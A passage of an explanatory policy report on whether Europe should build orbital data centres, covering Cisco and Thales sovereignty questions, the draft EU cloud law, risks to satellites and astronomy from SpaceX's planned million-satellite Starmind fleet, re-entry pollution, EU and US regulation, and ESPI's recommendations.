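| Links to customers | Starlink | Not announced | Mostly European fibre |

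The case against the partnership is that a system meant to free Europe from American technology would start with an American company, Cisco, in charge of networking and security. Both jobs are sensitive because network equipment carries all of the customers' traffic and security software must monitor activity on the system. Cisco must obey American export controls and sanctions, so the US government could order it to stop supplying parts or updates. Critics can also point out that Europe has its own network equipment makers, Nokia and Ericsson.

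#### Cisco's reply

In September 2025, Cisco responded to this kind of criticism with Sovereign Critical Infrastructure, a range of ground-based equipment for European customers who want full control of their networks. According to Cisco's press release (2025), customers run it on their own premises in an "air-gapped" environment, with no connection to the internet or to Cisco's systems. Cisco says it therefore cannot hand over customers' data if a government demands it, and cannot impair or shut down a product.

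That protects well against the CLOUD Act, which applies only to data that a company can access, but less well against export controls. Techzine's *Cisco Sovereign Critical Infrastructure now available in Europe* explains that the range is a new licensing model for existing products. A customer could keep using equipment it already had, but it would still depend on an American company for new equipment and security updates.

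Cisco's explanation concerns customers' own sites and does not mention satellites. A satellite used to sell computing cannot be air-gapped in the usual sense, because customers reach it only through a network. But its operator could keep it separate from Cisco's systems, hold all the keys and install updates itself after checking them. The US government would have little day-to-day power over the system if Cisco only sold equipment on those terms, but the critics would be right if Cisco managed the network or monitored its security remotely.

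Thales, which owns two-thirds of Thales Alenia Space, already combines American technology with European control in cloud services on the ground. Its subsidiary S3NS offers a cloud service in France based on Google's technology. In May 2026 Thales announced a similar service in Germany, run by a new company that Thales will fully own and control. The same model could work in orbit, with Thales Alenia Space or another European company operating satellites that contain Cisco's equipment. This would do more to protect customers' data than to secure the supply of technology.

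### What would the EU's cloud law change?

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would set rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy, with four levels of protection. Propp reports the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would fall under each level.

| Level | Main requirement for the provider | Share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|
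| 1 | An EU company or subsidiary hosts the data on servers in the EU | About 70% |
| 2 | Foreign governments cannot get at the data or switch off the service | About 20% |
| 3 | Nobody outside the EU controls the provider, unless the Commission has recognized its country | Under 10% |
| 4 | Nobody outside the EU controls the provider or its software | About 1% |

Each level includes the requirements of the ones below it. Mondaq concludes that to reach Level 3, an American company would need a joint venture with a European partner, as Google has with S3NS.

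#### Would a satellite qualify?

The Level 1 requirement could exclude every satellite, including one that Europeans own, build and launch, because orbit is not EU territory. Propp says it requires servers "within EU territory", and Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, refers to infrastructure located in the EU. A satellite that fails Level 1 fails all four levels, and no public body could buy its services under the normal rules.

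The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the requirement differently, as processing and storage "within an EU infrastructure". A satellite registered in France could arguably meet that, so the wording of the final law will matter a great deal to anyone who wants to sell orbital computing to European governments. Lawmakers could settle the question with one sentence that treats satellites registered in a member state as part of the EU, much as the Space Station treaty does for patents.

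The draft allows exceptions where no adequate or comparable service exists. A defence ministry that needs satellite images analysed within minutes might qualify, but an ordinary chatbot would not, since data centres on the ground can run one.

Starmind would fail Level 1 under the territorial reading, and it would fail Level 3 under any reading unless the Commission recognized the United States. Private companies could still use it. Propp notes that the EU might later extend the rules to private contracts in critical sectors.

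The system from Cisco and Thales Alenia Space could reach Level 3 if it passed the location test and Europeans owned and ran it. Level 4 would be much harder, because Cisco develops its software in the US. The chips would not count against the system at any level. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) criticize the draft for leaving hardware out of the assessment, even though software and hardware depend on each other. A European data centre full of Nvidia chips could thus count as sovereign, whether in orbit or on the ground.

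#### Where the law stands

The Cloud and AI Development Act is still a proposal. According to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), members of the European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November. On 18 November the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the act as in progress. Mondaq does not expect Parliament and the member states to adopt it before 2027.

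Critics disagree about whether the draft goes too far. Warso and Irion think it would probably preserve the status quo, because about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at Level 1 and Level 2 would still leave room for American companies. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argues that the most important cloud and AI services cannot realistically be fully insulated from foreign control. A technology lobby group says leaving American providers could cost Europe billions (Hale, 2026, *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions*). The group's estimate needs independent checking, because American cloud companies would lose business if their European customers left. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) reported on 27 November that the draft's advantages for European providers may not survive in the final text.

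Even if they do survive, they may not be enough. According to Propp, OVHcloud estimates that European providers need 15% of public contracts closed to foreign companies to reach a competitive size. Levels 3 and 4 together would cover about 11% at most. A European satellite operator would have to compete with OVHcloud and others for that small market, and its costs would be much higher.

### Is orbit better than a sovereign data centre on the ground?

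For most public and commercial data, a European-owned data centre on the ground is a better way to gain independence than one in orbit. It is on EU territory, so courts and inspectors can reach it. It needs no rocket, its operator can repair it, and it can use several competing fibre networks.

Building on the ground is also much cheaper. Based on 2026 figures from Nishball and colleagues, the same budget would house about eight times as many European-controlled chips on the ground as in orbit. The draft act supports this route too. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), it is meant to achieve the planned tripling of the EU's data-centre capacity, partly by making permits easier to get in "acceleration zones".

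Data centres in orbit would not have to wait for a grid connection, but they would depend on launches, and Europe has few rockets.

Processing data in orbit has an advantage when the data is collected there. If a European satellite finds a warship in its own images and sends the position over a European link, no foreign cloud company has to handle the images. Governments already value that, which is why the case for Leonardo's constellation on sovereignty grounds is stronger than the case for a general-purpose orbital data centre. The constellation needs only a few satellites, and their computers can be far less powerful than Starmind's.

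Some supporters may see a European orbital data centre as insurance in case computing in space becomes cheap. A 1 MW demonstration would give European companies experience with cooling, radiation and operations that they could not easily buy from SpaceX. It would not give Europe independent capacity, because 1 MW is a tiny fraction of what Europe's governments and companies use.

### Would data be safer in orbit?

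A satellite is safe from the floods, power cuts and break-ins by thieves or saboteurs that threaten data centres on the ground. A fire destroyed one of OVH's data centres in Strasbourg in March 2021, and some customers lost data permanently. In November 2024, two communications cables in the Baltic Sea broke within two days, and European governments suspected sabotage.

An orbital data centre would still rely on ground stations and cables. Two undersea cables serve Svalbard, which has one of the world's largest satellite stations. When one cable stopped working in January 2022, the station stayed online through the other. An attacker who cut both could isolate the station without attacking any satellites, so an operator would need several stations far apart.

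The best-known attack on a satellite service in Europe was also on the ground network. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT service and disabled tens of thousands of modems, but did not harm the satellite. Operators lost their remote connection to about 5,800 German wind turbines. The attack is a reason to worry less about missiles and more about who manages the network. In the European plan, network management is the part closest to Cisco's expertise.

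#### Jamming and attack

An enemy can jam a radio link by sending a stronger signal on the same frequency. Laser links are much harder to jam because their beams are so narrow, but clouds block those to the ground, so an operator would probably keep radio as a backup, as SpaceX plans to do for commands. Jamming usually affects one area and ends when the jammer is switched off, so it would interrupt work without destroying the satellite.

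Some countries can also destroy satellites. Russia blew up one of its own in a test in November 2021, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in September 2025 that two Russian satellites were following satellites that the German armed forces use. American officials have said that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable many countries' satellites, so even a very large constellation would not be safe.

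A larger constellation can better withstand small attacks. SpaceX could lose ten of 100,000 satellites with little effect. A European system of eight or nine satellites the size of AI1 would lose more than a tenth of its computing power with each satellite lost, and replacing one could take a year or more. On the ground, an operator can move work to another building within minutes if it has prepared for that.

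A country that fears invasion might benefit from keeping a backup of its most important records in orbit, where no army could seize it. Estonia protects its government data more cheaply by keeping copies in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, on servers with protection similar to an embassy's. A copy in orbit would be further from an invader, but Estonia would have to replace the satellite about every five years.

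## What would Starmind mean for Europe even if Europe builds nothing?

A full Starmind fleet would crowd the orbits European satellites use, damage European telescopes' images and leave far more metal in the upper atmosphere than today's satellites do. Europe cannot veto the fleet. The EU and its member states can set conditions for companies that want European customers, but the US is already preparing to mirror such conditions.

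One million satellites would be about 70 times the number now orbiting the Earth, which is over 14,000 according to *Beyond the limit* (2026), a press release from the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs large telescopes in Chile for 16 European countries. Dead satellites and debris bring the total to 32,000 objects.

### Would European satellites be at risk?

Satellites in crossing orbits meet at around 10 km a second, fast enough for a fragment of a few centimetres to destroy a satellite. Operators compare predicted paths, and if a collision looks too likely, one of them moves its satellite, which uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work. In September 2019 ESA had to move its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus away from a Starlink satellite, because a fault in SpaceX's alert system had kept the company from seeing the latest warning.

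SpaceX now makes most of the avoidance manoeuvres itself. It reported about 144,000 by Starlink satellites in the six months to May 2025, or roughly 40 a year for each satellite. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than 100,000 manoeuvres a day. Software would handle nearly all of them, but a European operator would have to keep checking its own plans against the satellites' constantly changing paths.

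Amazon and Viasat told the FCC that the fleet would crowd low orbits. In its March reply, SpaceX calculated that Starmind would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. SpaceX treated each orbital plane as a ring-shaped tube 1 km thick, and its arithmetic is right. But the share of space filled is a poor measure of risk, because it doesn't show how dangerous the tubes are for spacecraft that have to cross them.

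The EU's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, which map floods and sea ice, would constantly cross the Starmind constellation. They fly at about 693 km, and SpaceX's representative layout puts roughly 250,000 satellites between 686 and 718 km. If those satellites were scattered at random through the band, each Sentinel-1 satellite would pass within a kilometre of one about two dozen times a day. The real number could be far lower, because SpaceX keeps its satellites in an orderly pattern and could leave a gap at that height. A pass at one kilometre is also safe if both operators know their satellites' positions accurately.

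SpaceX says it would release satellites at low altitude and, as with Starlink, check them for a few days before raising them over about two weeks. It publishes updated paths roughly every hour and says it moves its satellites at lower levels of risk than any other operator. It also offers NASA detailed deployment schedules under existing agreements. European agencies would need to negotiate similar agreements to get more than the public data.

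#### Satellites that fail

SpaceX told the FCC that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive. At that rate, Starmind's planned fleet of a million would include about 100 inactive satellites. However, SpaceX's figure leaves out failed satellites that have already fallen, because Starlink satellites fly so low that air drag removes dead ones within a few years. About half of the Starmind fleet would fly between 946 and 1,002 km, where a dead satellite stays in orbit for centuries. If one in a thousand failed there, each generation would leave about 500 dead satellites in orbit, each at least 70 metres long.

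A collision at that height would also threaten satellites below it, because fragments sink slowly over decades. They would pass through the orbits of Europe's Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-3 observation satellites and its MetOp weather satellites, which fly between about 780 and 820 km, in the gap between Starmind's main bands. In its statement on the approval, ESO warned of "major chain collisions", in which fragments from one crash cause the next. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of this for Starmind, since SpaceX says it will do the detailed analysis once it has settled the design and the altitudes.

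### What would telescopes lose?

A sunlit satellite leaves a bright trail across a long-exposure image, and the trail hides whatever is behind it. The damage depends on the number of satellites and their brightness. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with lower numbers for brighter objects, and a difference of one magnitude means a factor of about 2.5 in brightness. The International Astronomical Union wants satellites to be fainter than magnitude 7, which is too faint to see with the naked eye.

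*Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) simulated the effect on two telescopes in Chile: ESO's Very Large Telescope (VLT) and the American-funded Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which photographs large areas of sky at once. The ranges below run from the value straight overhead to the value 30° above the horizon in the Sun's direction, about an hour and 40 minutes after sunset.

| Satellites | Magnitude at 550 km | Telescope | Trails per image | Share of image lost |
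|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,526 | 7 | VLT | 0.1–0.8 | 0.1–0.6% |
| 1 million | 7 | VLT | 4–12 | 6–16% |
| 1 million | 7 | Rubin | 12–31 | 1–3% |
| 1 million | 6 | Rubin | 12–31 | 39% to over 100% |
| 1 million | 5 | Rubin | 12–31 | Over 100% |

A loss above 100% means the average pixel is spoiled more than once. Rubin's losses rise so steeply because a trail brighter than magnitude 7 overloads its detector and produces ghost trails in neighbouring chips. These figures assume 15-second exposures, and the observatory is moving to 30 seconds, which would double the number of trails.

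At worst, the VLT would lose 28% of an image. Losses would stay above 1% except for about two hours a night in spring and autumn and four in winter. Half of the fleet is to fly in dawn-dusk orbits, where satellites are visible mainly around twilight, but Hainaut modelled those satellites as spread over ordinary orbits, which probably makes the late-night figures too high.

*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) kept the dawn-dusk orbits and simulated a year of planned Rubin observations. On the worst nights, up to 80% of the telescope's fields contained at least one trail, and the yearly average was about 20%. Even a tenth of the fleet left trails throughout the year. Typical satellites reached magnitude 6, and reflections from the solar panels reached magnitude 2 to 4, as bright as prominent stars.

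The model satellite needs 400 kW, however, while SpaceX's AI1 has at most 150 kW for computing. If its panels were proportionally smaller, AI1 would be about one magnitude fainter than the model and close to the recommended brightness limit. The reflections would still be far brighter than the limit.

Observations of real satellites support the simulations. *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026) used 32 million brightness measurements from 2025. It concludes that with a million satellites, nearly all images a few degrees wide could be compromised for several hours each night, even with exposures of a few seconds.

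#### Chile and Europe would see different skies

Much of the harm to European astronomy would happen in Chile, where ESO has its Paranal observatory and is building its Extremely Large Telescope. About half of Starmind's satellites would fly in orbits tilted 30° to the equator, and satellites in such orbits bunch up near their northern and southern limits. Paranal, at 25° south, is almost directly below the southern limit. From Berlin, the same satellites would never rise more than about 10° above the southern horizon.

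People in Europe would mostly notice the dawn-dusk satellites. *Rings in the Sky* (2026) argues that orbital data centres could become some of the most prominent structures in the sky. If SpaceX misses its brightness target, ESO expects hundreds of satellites to be visible to the naked eye for much of the night, and several thousand at times. In Hainaut's example, nearly 2,000 are visible an hour after sunset if they reach magnitude 5, which is about six times as bright as magnitude 7.

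#### How many satellites could astronomy tolerate?

Hainaut recommends a limit of about 100,000 satellites across all operators, all fainter than magnitude 7. The VLT loses up to 3% of its observing time to equipment failures, and he uses the same figure as the limit for losses to satellites. With a million satellites, it would lose up to 28% of an image, so with 100,000 it would lose about 2.8%.

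The limit of 100,000 satellites is a judgement about acceptable losses, and Hainaut would prefer 50,000. Communications constellations already planned would use more than 60,000 of the 100,000. SpaceX's licence requires 100,000 Starmind satellites by November 2035, which would fill the limit on their own.

SpaceX has made magnitude 7 a design goal and is testing ways to shade the satellites and to turn their panels and radiators so that less light reaches the ground. Hainaut thinks this goal may be optimistic for satellites with such large panels, and most satellites today are brighter than that, according to Jangid and colleagues. Meeting the goal would spare Rubin the worst losses in the table, but the VLT would still lose 6–16%, because its camera records even very faint satellites as trails. ESO expected much milder effects in 2020, when its study found that 26,000 planned satellites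 would "moderately" affect its large telescopes.

#### Radio noise and heat

Radio telescopes pick up signals from satellites' antennas and stray noise from their electronics. Astronomers using LOFAR, a European radio telescope centred in the Netherlands, reported in 2024 that newer Starlink satellites leaked up to 32 times as much noise as older ones.

The American Astronomical Society argued that Starmind's transmitters would together cause serious interference. SpaceX replied that interference would not grow with the size of the fleet, because each satellite would use radio only when its lasers fail. It also cited an agreement with American observatories to steer beams away from them. This answers the concern about antennas well, but it does not address radio leakage from the electronics, and each AI1 satellite would carry a full rack of computers.

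Infrared telescopes would also detect the heat from the radiators. SpaceX acknowledges this and says no widely accepted standard exists for such emissions. It is working with the US National Science Foundation on models and guidelines.

### What would 550 re-entries a day do?

If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million in orbit. About 550 old ones would come down every day:

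1,000,000 ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ 548

Starlink satellites are usually designed to last five years. SpaceX has not settled Starmind's final design, so its satellites might last longer, and a ten-year life would halve the number.

The number of re-entries also depends on how SpaceX disposes of the satellites. SpaceX says each one will carry enough propellant to reach its orbit, stay there and leave at the end of its life. Most would burn up in the atmosphere, but the FCC has yet to decide whether SpaceX may leave some in space. If SpaceX disposed of the upper half of the fleet in high orbits, re-entries would fall to about 275 a day, but it would leave 100,000 dead satellites in space each year.

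At about two tonnes per AI1 satellite, 550 satellites a day add up to roughly 400,000 tonnes a year. Most estimates of the natural dust reaching Earth from space are between 5,000 and 40,000 tonnes a year.

A burning satellite turns part of its aluminium into fine particles of aluminium oxide. These can take decades to sink into the ozone layer, where they help chlorine destroy ozone. Researchers at the University of Southern California estimated in 2024 that a 250 kg satellite produces about 30 kg of these particles. They expected the constellations planned at the time to produce about 360 tonnes a year. At the same ratio, Starmind would produce about 48,000 tonnes.

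That extrapolation is crude, because an AI1 may contain proportionally less aluminium and nobody has good measurements of how much of a satellite becomes fine particles. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, Starmind would still produce more than ten times as much as all the constellations in that study. High-altitude winds would spread the particles around the world, so Europe would be affected wherever the satellites came down.

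#### Launches

Replacing 200,000 satellites a year would take 11 to 18 Starship flights a day, at the estimated 30 to 50 satellites per flight. A full Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, so these flights would emit about 12 to 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than 1% of the EU's emissions. Soot is a greater concern because it stays in the stratosphere for years and absorbs sunlight, whereas rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene in Falcon 9, but scientists have few measurements from large methane rockets.

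SpaceX argues that reusable rockets reduce emissions per tonne launched, which is true but does not help much if the tonnage rises a hundredfold. More usefully, it promises to start with far fewer satellites than the licence allows, measure the effects and adjust before expanding. It also offers to time some re-entries so that scientists can observe them, and names ESA among its partners in this work. These commitments are voluntary, and SpaceX has not said what measurement would make it stop.

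#### Falling debris

Starmind satellites in the 30° orbits never fly further north than about 30° latitude, so their debris could not land on the European mainland. It could land on parts of the EU closer to the equator, such as the Canary Islands, French Guiana and Réunion. The other satellites pass over the whole EU. If they came down at random, about two a day would come down over EU territory. SpaceX could avoid this by steering them towards the ocean, though parts of a Falcon 9 upper stage landed near Poznań in Poland in February 2025 after SpaceX lost control of it.

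### Who weighed these objections?

ESO, the Royal Astronomical Society and the International Astronomical Union sent the FCC a joint response based on Hainaut's study. It was one of nearly 1,500 comments on the application. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

In March, SpaceX argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, excludes effects "located entirely outside" US jurisdiction. SpaceX included the effects of satellites' operations and their descent from orbit. In September, the FCC exempted space activities from reviews under that law, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026).

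SpaceX notes that other US agencies review launches, but those reviews look mainly at effects around the launch site rather than at the effects of a satellite burning up over the Pacific five years later. Europeans have less say than Americans because they cannot vote for a Congress that might change the law. ESO's director general, Andreas Kaufer, responded to the approval by calling for international mechanisms to assess projects whose effects cross borders.

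### What power does Europe have?

#### Frequencies

Governments register satellite operators' frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In the bands Starmind would use, governments with earlier registrations can insist that newcomers coordinate with them. The ITU's deadlines for large constellations match the ones in the FCC licence. If an operator has launched too few satellites by a deadline, the ITU shrinks its registration in proportion.

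European governments can use this system to protect their own satellites' signals, but not to stop Starmind. The ITU does not judge collision risk, brightness or pollution, and its rules do not cover Starmind's laser links. Radio astronomers have a better opportunity at the ITU's next world conference in late 2027, which is due to consider protecting their telescopes from the combined noise of large constellations. Europe's governments usually agree on joint positions beforehand, and each has a vote.

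Under the Outer Space Treaty, European governments can also ask the US for consultations if they expect harmful interference with their own activities in space. If a Starmind satellite caused damage on the ground in Europe, the US would be liable without proof of fault. Canada used the same rule after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its territory in 1978, and received C$3 million. For damage in orbit, a European government would have to prove fault, which would be hard among a million satellites.

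#### Permission to serve customers

National regulators decide whether a satellite company may use radio frequencies in their country. France's regulator licensed Starlink in 2021. The country's highest administrative court cancelled the licence in April 2022 because the regulator had not consulted the public, and the regulator granted a new one two months later.

Starmind itself needs few such permissions, because it can send results to ground stations elsewhere. But it relies on Starlink to relay its data, and Starlink needs permission wherever it has customers. In theory, a government could make Starlink's licence depend on how SpaceX runs Starmind. It would need a legal basis for that, and if the country's rural households or armed forces use Starlink, the government would be threatening a service its own country needs.

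#### The EU Space Act

The EU Space Act is Europe's best chance to influence Starmind, because it would regulate how satellites operate in orbit as well as how they use radio. The European Commission proposed it in June 2025, seven months before SpaceX applied for its licence. Parliament's industry committee backed it in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). Parliament and the member states must still agree on a final text, and the Commission's draft would apply only from 2030.

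The act covers safety, cybersecurity and sustainability, including collisions, debris and light pollution. The committee also wants a common method for calculating a mission's lifetime environmental footprint, on Earth and in space. Under the Commission's draft, requirements become stricter as constellations grow. The top category starts at 1,000 satellites, and Starmind would be a thousand times that size.

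Foreign companies that sell space services or data in the EU would have to register and meet the same standards as European ones. The Commission could accept another country's rules as equivalent, but that would be hard to justify for the US on light pollution, which the FCC says it has no power to regulate.

Two things limit what the act could do about Starmind. The draft was written with communications and observation satellites in mind, and a company that sells answers from an AI model may not count as selling a space service. Lawmakers could fix that by naming orbital computing in the text. The harder problem is that the EU can only keep SpaceX out of its own market. If SpaceX gave up European customers and launched the fleet for everyone else, the trails, re-entries and close passes would be the same.

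SpaceX may not want to give them up. Building one design that meets EU rules would also be cheaper than keeping European work off certain satellites. The act would therefore have the most influence if it took effect before SpaceX settled on a design for mass production. SpaceX wants to launch its first AI1 in 2027.

The US government formally objected to the draft in November 2025, arguing that the act would heavily burden American companies and that its rules for the largest constellations singled them out. The complaint has some basis, because no European operator has 1,000 satellites. But risk grows with the number of satellites, and a European fleet of the same size would face the same rules. The centre-right EPP, the largest group in Parliament, will not reassure the US government by describing the committee's position mainly as support for European industry (EPP Group's *EPP boosts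 competitiveness in space*).

### Could the US retaliate?

The FCC is due to vote in December 2026 on a plan to restrict foreign satellite companies whose home countries restrict American ones. *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) quotes the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, as saying that foreign nations now apply "one set of regulations" to their own companies and a very different one to American providers. A yes vote would open a consultation on applying the same types of restrictions in the US, and binding rules would need another decision. *FCC Considers Reciprocal Restrictions on Foreign Satellite Operators Amid US-Europe Tensions* (Faleti, 2026) links the plan to disputes with Europe over spectrum and licensing.

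The plan would reverse FCC policy. Since 1997 the agency has presumed that satellites from other members of the World Trade Organization should have access to the American market, without checking how each country treats American satellites.

European satellite operators could lose business in the US. SES, based in Luxembourg, bought the satellite operator Intelsat in 2025 and has many American customers, including the US government. Eutelsat's OneWeb also sells in the US. A European orbital data centre would need the FCC's permission too if it used radio to serve Americans.

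How much European companies would lose depends on what the FCC means by "the same types". A literal copy of the EU's rules for fleets of more than 1,000 satellites would affect no European company. The FCC could do more harm by imposing rules that cost a similar amount to follow, or by delaying approvals. It would also have to decide what counts as a company's home country. OneWeb belongs to a French company but runs its network from London, so the FCC could penalise it for EU rules that the UK had no part in making.

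The Space Act should not trigger the plan as Carr describes it, because the act would apply the same standards to European and American operators. The US government could still argue that the act's size categories discriminate against American companies in practice. The EU would be in a weaker position if it reserved frequencies or public contracts for European companies, because those measures deliberately treat American companies differently.

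### Would a European constellation do the same harm?

A small one would add very little. The eight or nine satellites of a 1 MW demonstration would mean about two re-entries a year.

A large European system would do about as much harm as Starmind for the same amount of computing. The 1,300 blocks in ASCEND's 1 GW plan would have a total surface of about 8 square kilometres. An AI1 has roughly 700 square metres of solar panels and radiators, so 1 GW of them would cover about 6 square kilometres. Starmind looks much worse because its million AI1s would supply 120 GW.

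Fewer, larger satellites would leave fewer trails, but each trail would be brighter. With similar materials, an ASCEND block would reflect about nine times as much light as an AI1. Hainaut simulated 3,000 very bright satellites and found that Rubin would lose 2–6% of its images. If losses scale with the number of satellites, Rubin would lose about 1–3% to ASCEND's 1,300 blocks. Their orbit at 1,400 km would keep them in sunlight for more of the night, and any block that failed there would stay up for more than a thousand years unless a robot retrieved it.

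A European fleet would replace part of Starmind only if it took customers from SpaceX. Otherwise its satellites would add to Starmind's million and count towards the limit of 100,000 that European astronomers are asking the rest of the world to respect.

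## What courses are open to Europe, and who backs each?

Europe could build large orbital data centres, begin with in-orbit processing, buy capacity from others while building data centres on the ground, or stay out and press for limits on very large constellations. In-orbit processing has the widest support, because many people who want large orbital data centres also see it as the first step. No European public body appears to have committed money to anything beyond studies of orbital data centres. The EU's next long-term budget and ESA's next round of programmes could change that, but neither will provide money before 2028.

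| Course | European backers | First step | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build large orbital data centres | Thales Alenia Space, ESPI | A proof of concept in 2030 or 2031 | €0.9 billion for 10 MW; €37–92 billion for 1 GW |
| Begin with in-orbit processing | Leonardo, ESPI, start-ups | Government contracts for data processed in orbit | Nearly €500 million for about 20 satellites |
| Buy from others and build on the ground | European Commission for the ground; no named backer for buying orbital capacity | Pass the cloud law and build the AI gigafactories | €20 billion for four or five gigafactories |
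| Stay out and press for limits | ESO and other astronomers for limits; no named backer for staying out | Name orbital computing in the EU Space Act | Little public money, but a risk of US retaliation |

The costs in the first row include chips and launch. One gigawatt costs €92 billion at the prices used earlier for Starcloud. It would cost €37 billion if satellite prices fell to $13,000 per kilowatt and launch prices to $200 per kilogram.

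### What does ESPI recommend?

*Constellating Compute*, a policy brief ESPI published in August 2026, warns that if China's lead grows much larger, Europe may have to rely on others to process its own space data and could lose access to it, Euronews reported. The evidence is mostly a record of Chinese policy. Beijing's city government helped write orbital data centres into a strategy, called for project proposals in June, and set up an innovation centre where rival companies work together. These steps are good evidence that China is serious, but they do not show that computing in orbit is profitable.

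The warning concerns data that satellites collect, not AI computing for users on the ground. This is easy to miss because ESPI's November 2025 report used "space-based data centres" to cover cloud computing, edge computing and storage in space. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) adds to the confusion by citing the €535 billion forecast for the whole data-centre market as commercial backing for data centres in space, although the advantage it describes is processing data close to the satellite that collected it.

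ESPI's 2025 report also made the larger claim, that "sovereign European SBDC [space-based data centre] capacity is not optional; it is essential". It based this on the conflict between European privacy law and the US CLOUD Act, but a European-owned data centre on the ground would address that conflict just as well.

*Europe is significantly behind in orbital calculations*, a summary on a Ukrainian government website, lists five recommendations from an ESPI report dated 5 August, apparently the same brief:

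- The EU should treat orbital data centres as a priority for technological sovereignty.
- Its 2028–2034 research programme should include a flagship project.
- ESA and the EU should create early demand by signing contracts for data processing in space.
- A "European ODC Challenge" should support start-ups.
- Europe should help to write international standards and rules.

The contracts are the easiest to start, because agencies already buy satellite data and could ask for processed results instead. The computing challenge has a precedent in ESA's competition for new rockets. ESA signed contracts worth €197.8 million with Isar Aerospace, €186.9 million with Rocket Factory Augsburg and €169 million with PLD Space, according to Großwald's *ESA Signs Launcher Challenge Contracts With Isar, RFA and PLD Space*. Each contract depends on the company reaching orbit before 2028, and ESA's *First contracts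 kick off European Launcher Challenge* explains that the companies are paid as they meet milestones. A computing challenge could likewise pay only for satellites that run at full power for months. It would not be quick. ESA's members agreed on the rocket competition in November 2023, and the first contracts came in 2026.

### Building large orbital data centres

Thales Alenia Space has backed this course the longest and would make the hardware. It has promoted ASCEND's gigawatt plan since June 2024, and its agreement with Cisco of 2 December 2026 might advance the same goal. ESPI also supports the idea. Alessandro Golkar, a professor of spacecraft systems at the Technical University of Munich, called data centres in space "an ambitious target worth aiming for" in TUM's *Space-Based Data Centres*, but stressed the technical difficulty and the capital they would need.

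Golkar's university built the cost model for ESPI's 2025 report. It compares two ways to supply about a gigawatt from a sun-synchronous orbit:

| Design | Building cost relative to the ground | Running cost relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 96 stations of 10 MW | Comparable | Potentially lower |
| 6,700 satellites of 150 kW | Double | More than triple |

The result for the stations holds only if the computers last at least three years and launch prices fall considerably. Euronews' *Europe risks falling behind in space data centre race, new report warns* (2025) gives ESPI's threshold for launch prices as less than $400 per kilogram. The result also comes from comparing the stations with high-end data centres on the ground, which are expensive to build.

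Each satellite in the second design matches the peak power of SpaceX's AI1. ESPI's model is therefore evidence against a European copy of Starmind, though SpaceX's costs may be far lower than those in the model. The cheaper design needs large stations, which robots would probably have to assemble.

Europe would also need a new rocket. *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, reports that ESA is aiming for €280 per kilogram (about $320) with a super-heavy launcher, which would meet ESPI's threshold. But even the much smaller Ariane 6 cost roughly €4 billion to develop, and nobody has agreed to pay for the super-heavy launcher. The industry is already worried about depending on American rockets. *'SpaceX is a gatekeeper'* (Euronews, 5 December 2026) reported an industry chief's warning that Europe could be left with satellites it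 cannot launch.

Opponents can point to the higher cost of computing in orbit and the long wait for it. Speakers at the European Commission's workshop on 13 May thought full operation was "at least decades away", according to EU Space's *Orbital Data Centres workshop looks into the prospects of sovereign computing*. But Cisco and Thales Alenia Space promise full operation in the early 2030s. The two forecasts are compatible only if the companies mean a much smaller system than the speakers did.

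Supporters reply that Europe always waits too long, and their usual example is reusable rockets. Keith Sequeira, who heads a unit at the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for new technology, told the workshop that the EU too often watches what others do before it moves. But reusable rockets reduced the price of a service that customers were already buying, while an orbital data centre would at first sell a familiar service at a higher price. The comparison therefore supports early research better than early construction.

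### Beginning with in-orbit processing

According to the workshop, an analyst may wait up to 24 hours for a satellite image, which is too long to help a ship in distress or track a fire. In-orbit processing could shorten that delay. Leonardo, which described its constellation in February 2026, is already paying for this approach itself.

Edge Aerospace, a Luxembourg start-up founded in September 2024, backs the same approach. It flew its first demonstration on a SpaceX rocket in March 2026. In May ESA hired it to study whether orbital data centres make sense and what they might be used for. Its chief executive, Jarosław Jaworski, told Payload in *ESA Taps Edge Aerospace for Space Cloud Contract* that the near-term opportunity is processing data collected in orbit. He thinks only SpaceX could move part of AI training into space, because it makes almost everything itself.

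Jaworski sells this kind of computing, so his preference is unsurprising. His doubts about larger systems are more informative because a start-up in the field could raise money more easily by sharing the industry's grander hopes. European governments have paid for Edge's studies and early development, but Jaworski said 90% of its commercial contracts came from the US. That supports ESPI's call for early contracts more strongly than any comparison with China does.

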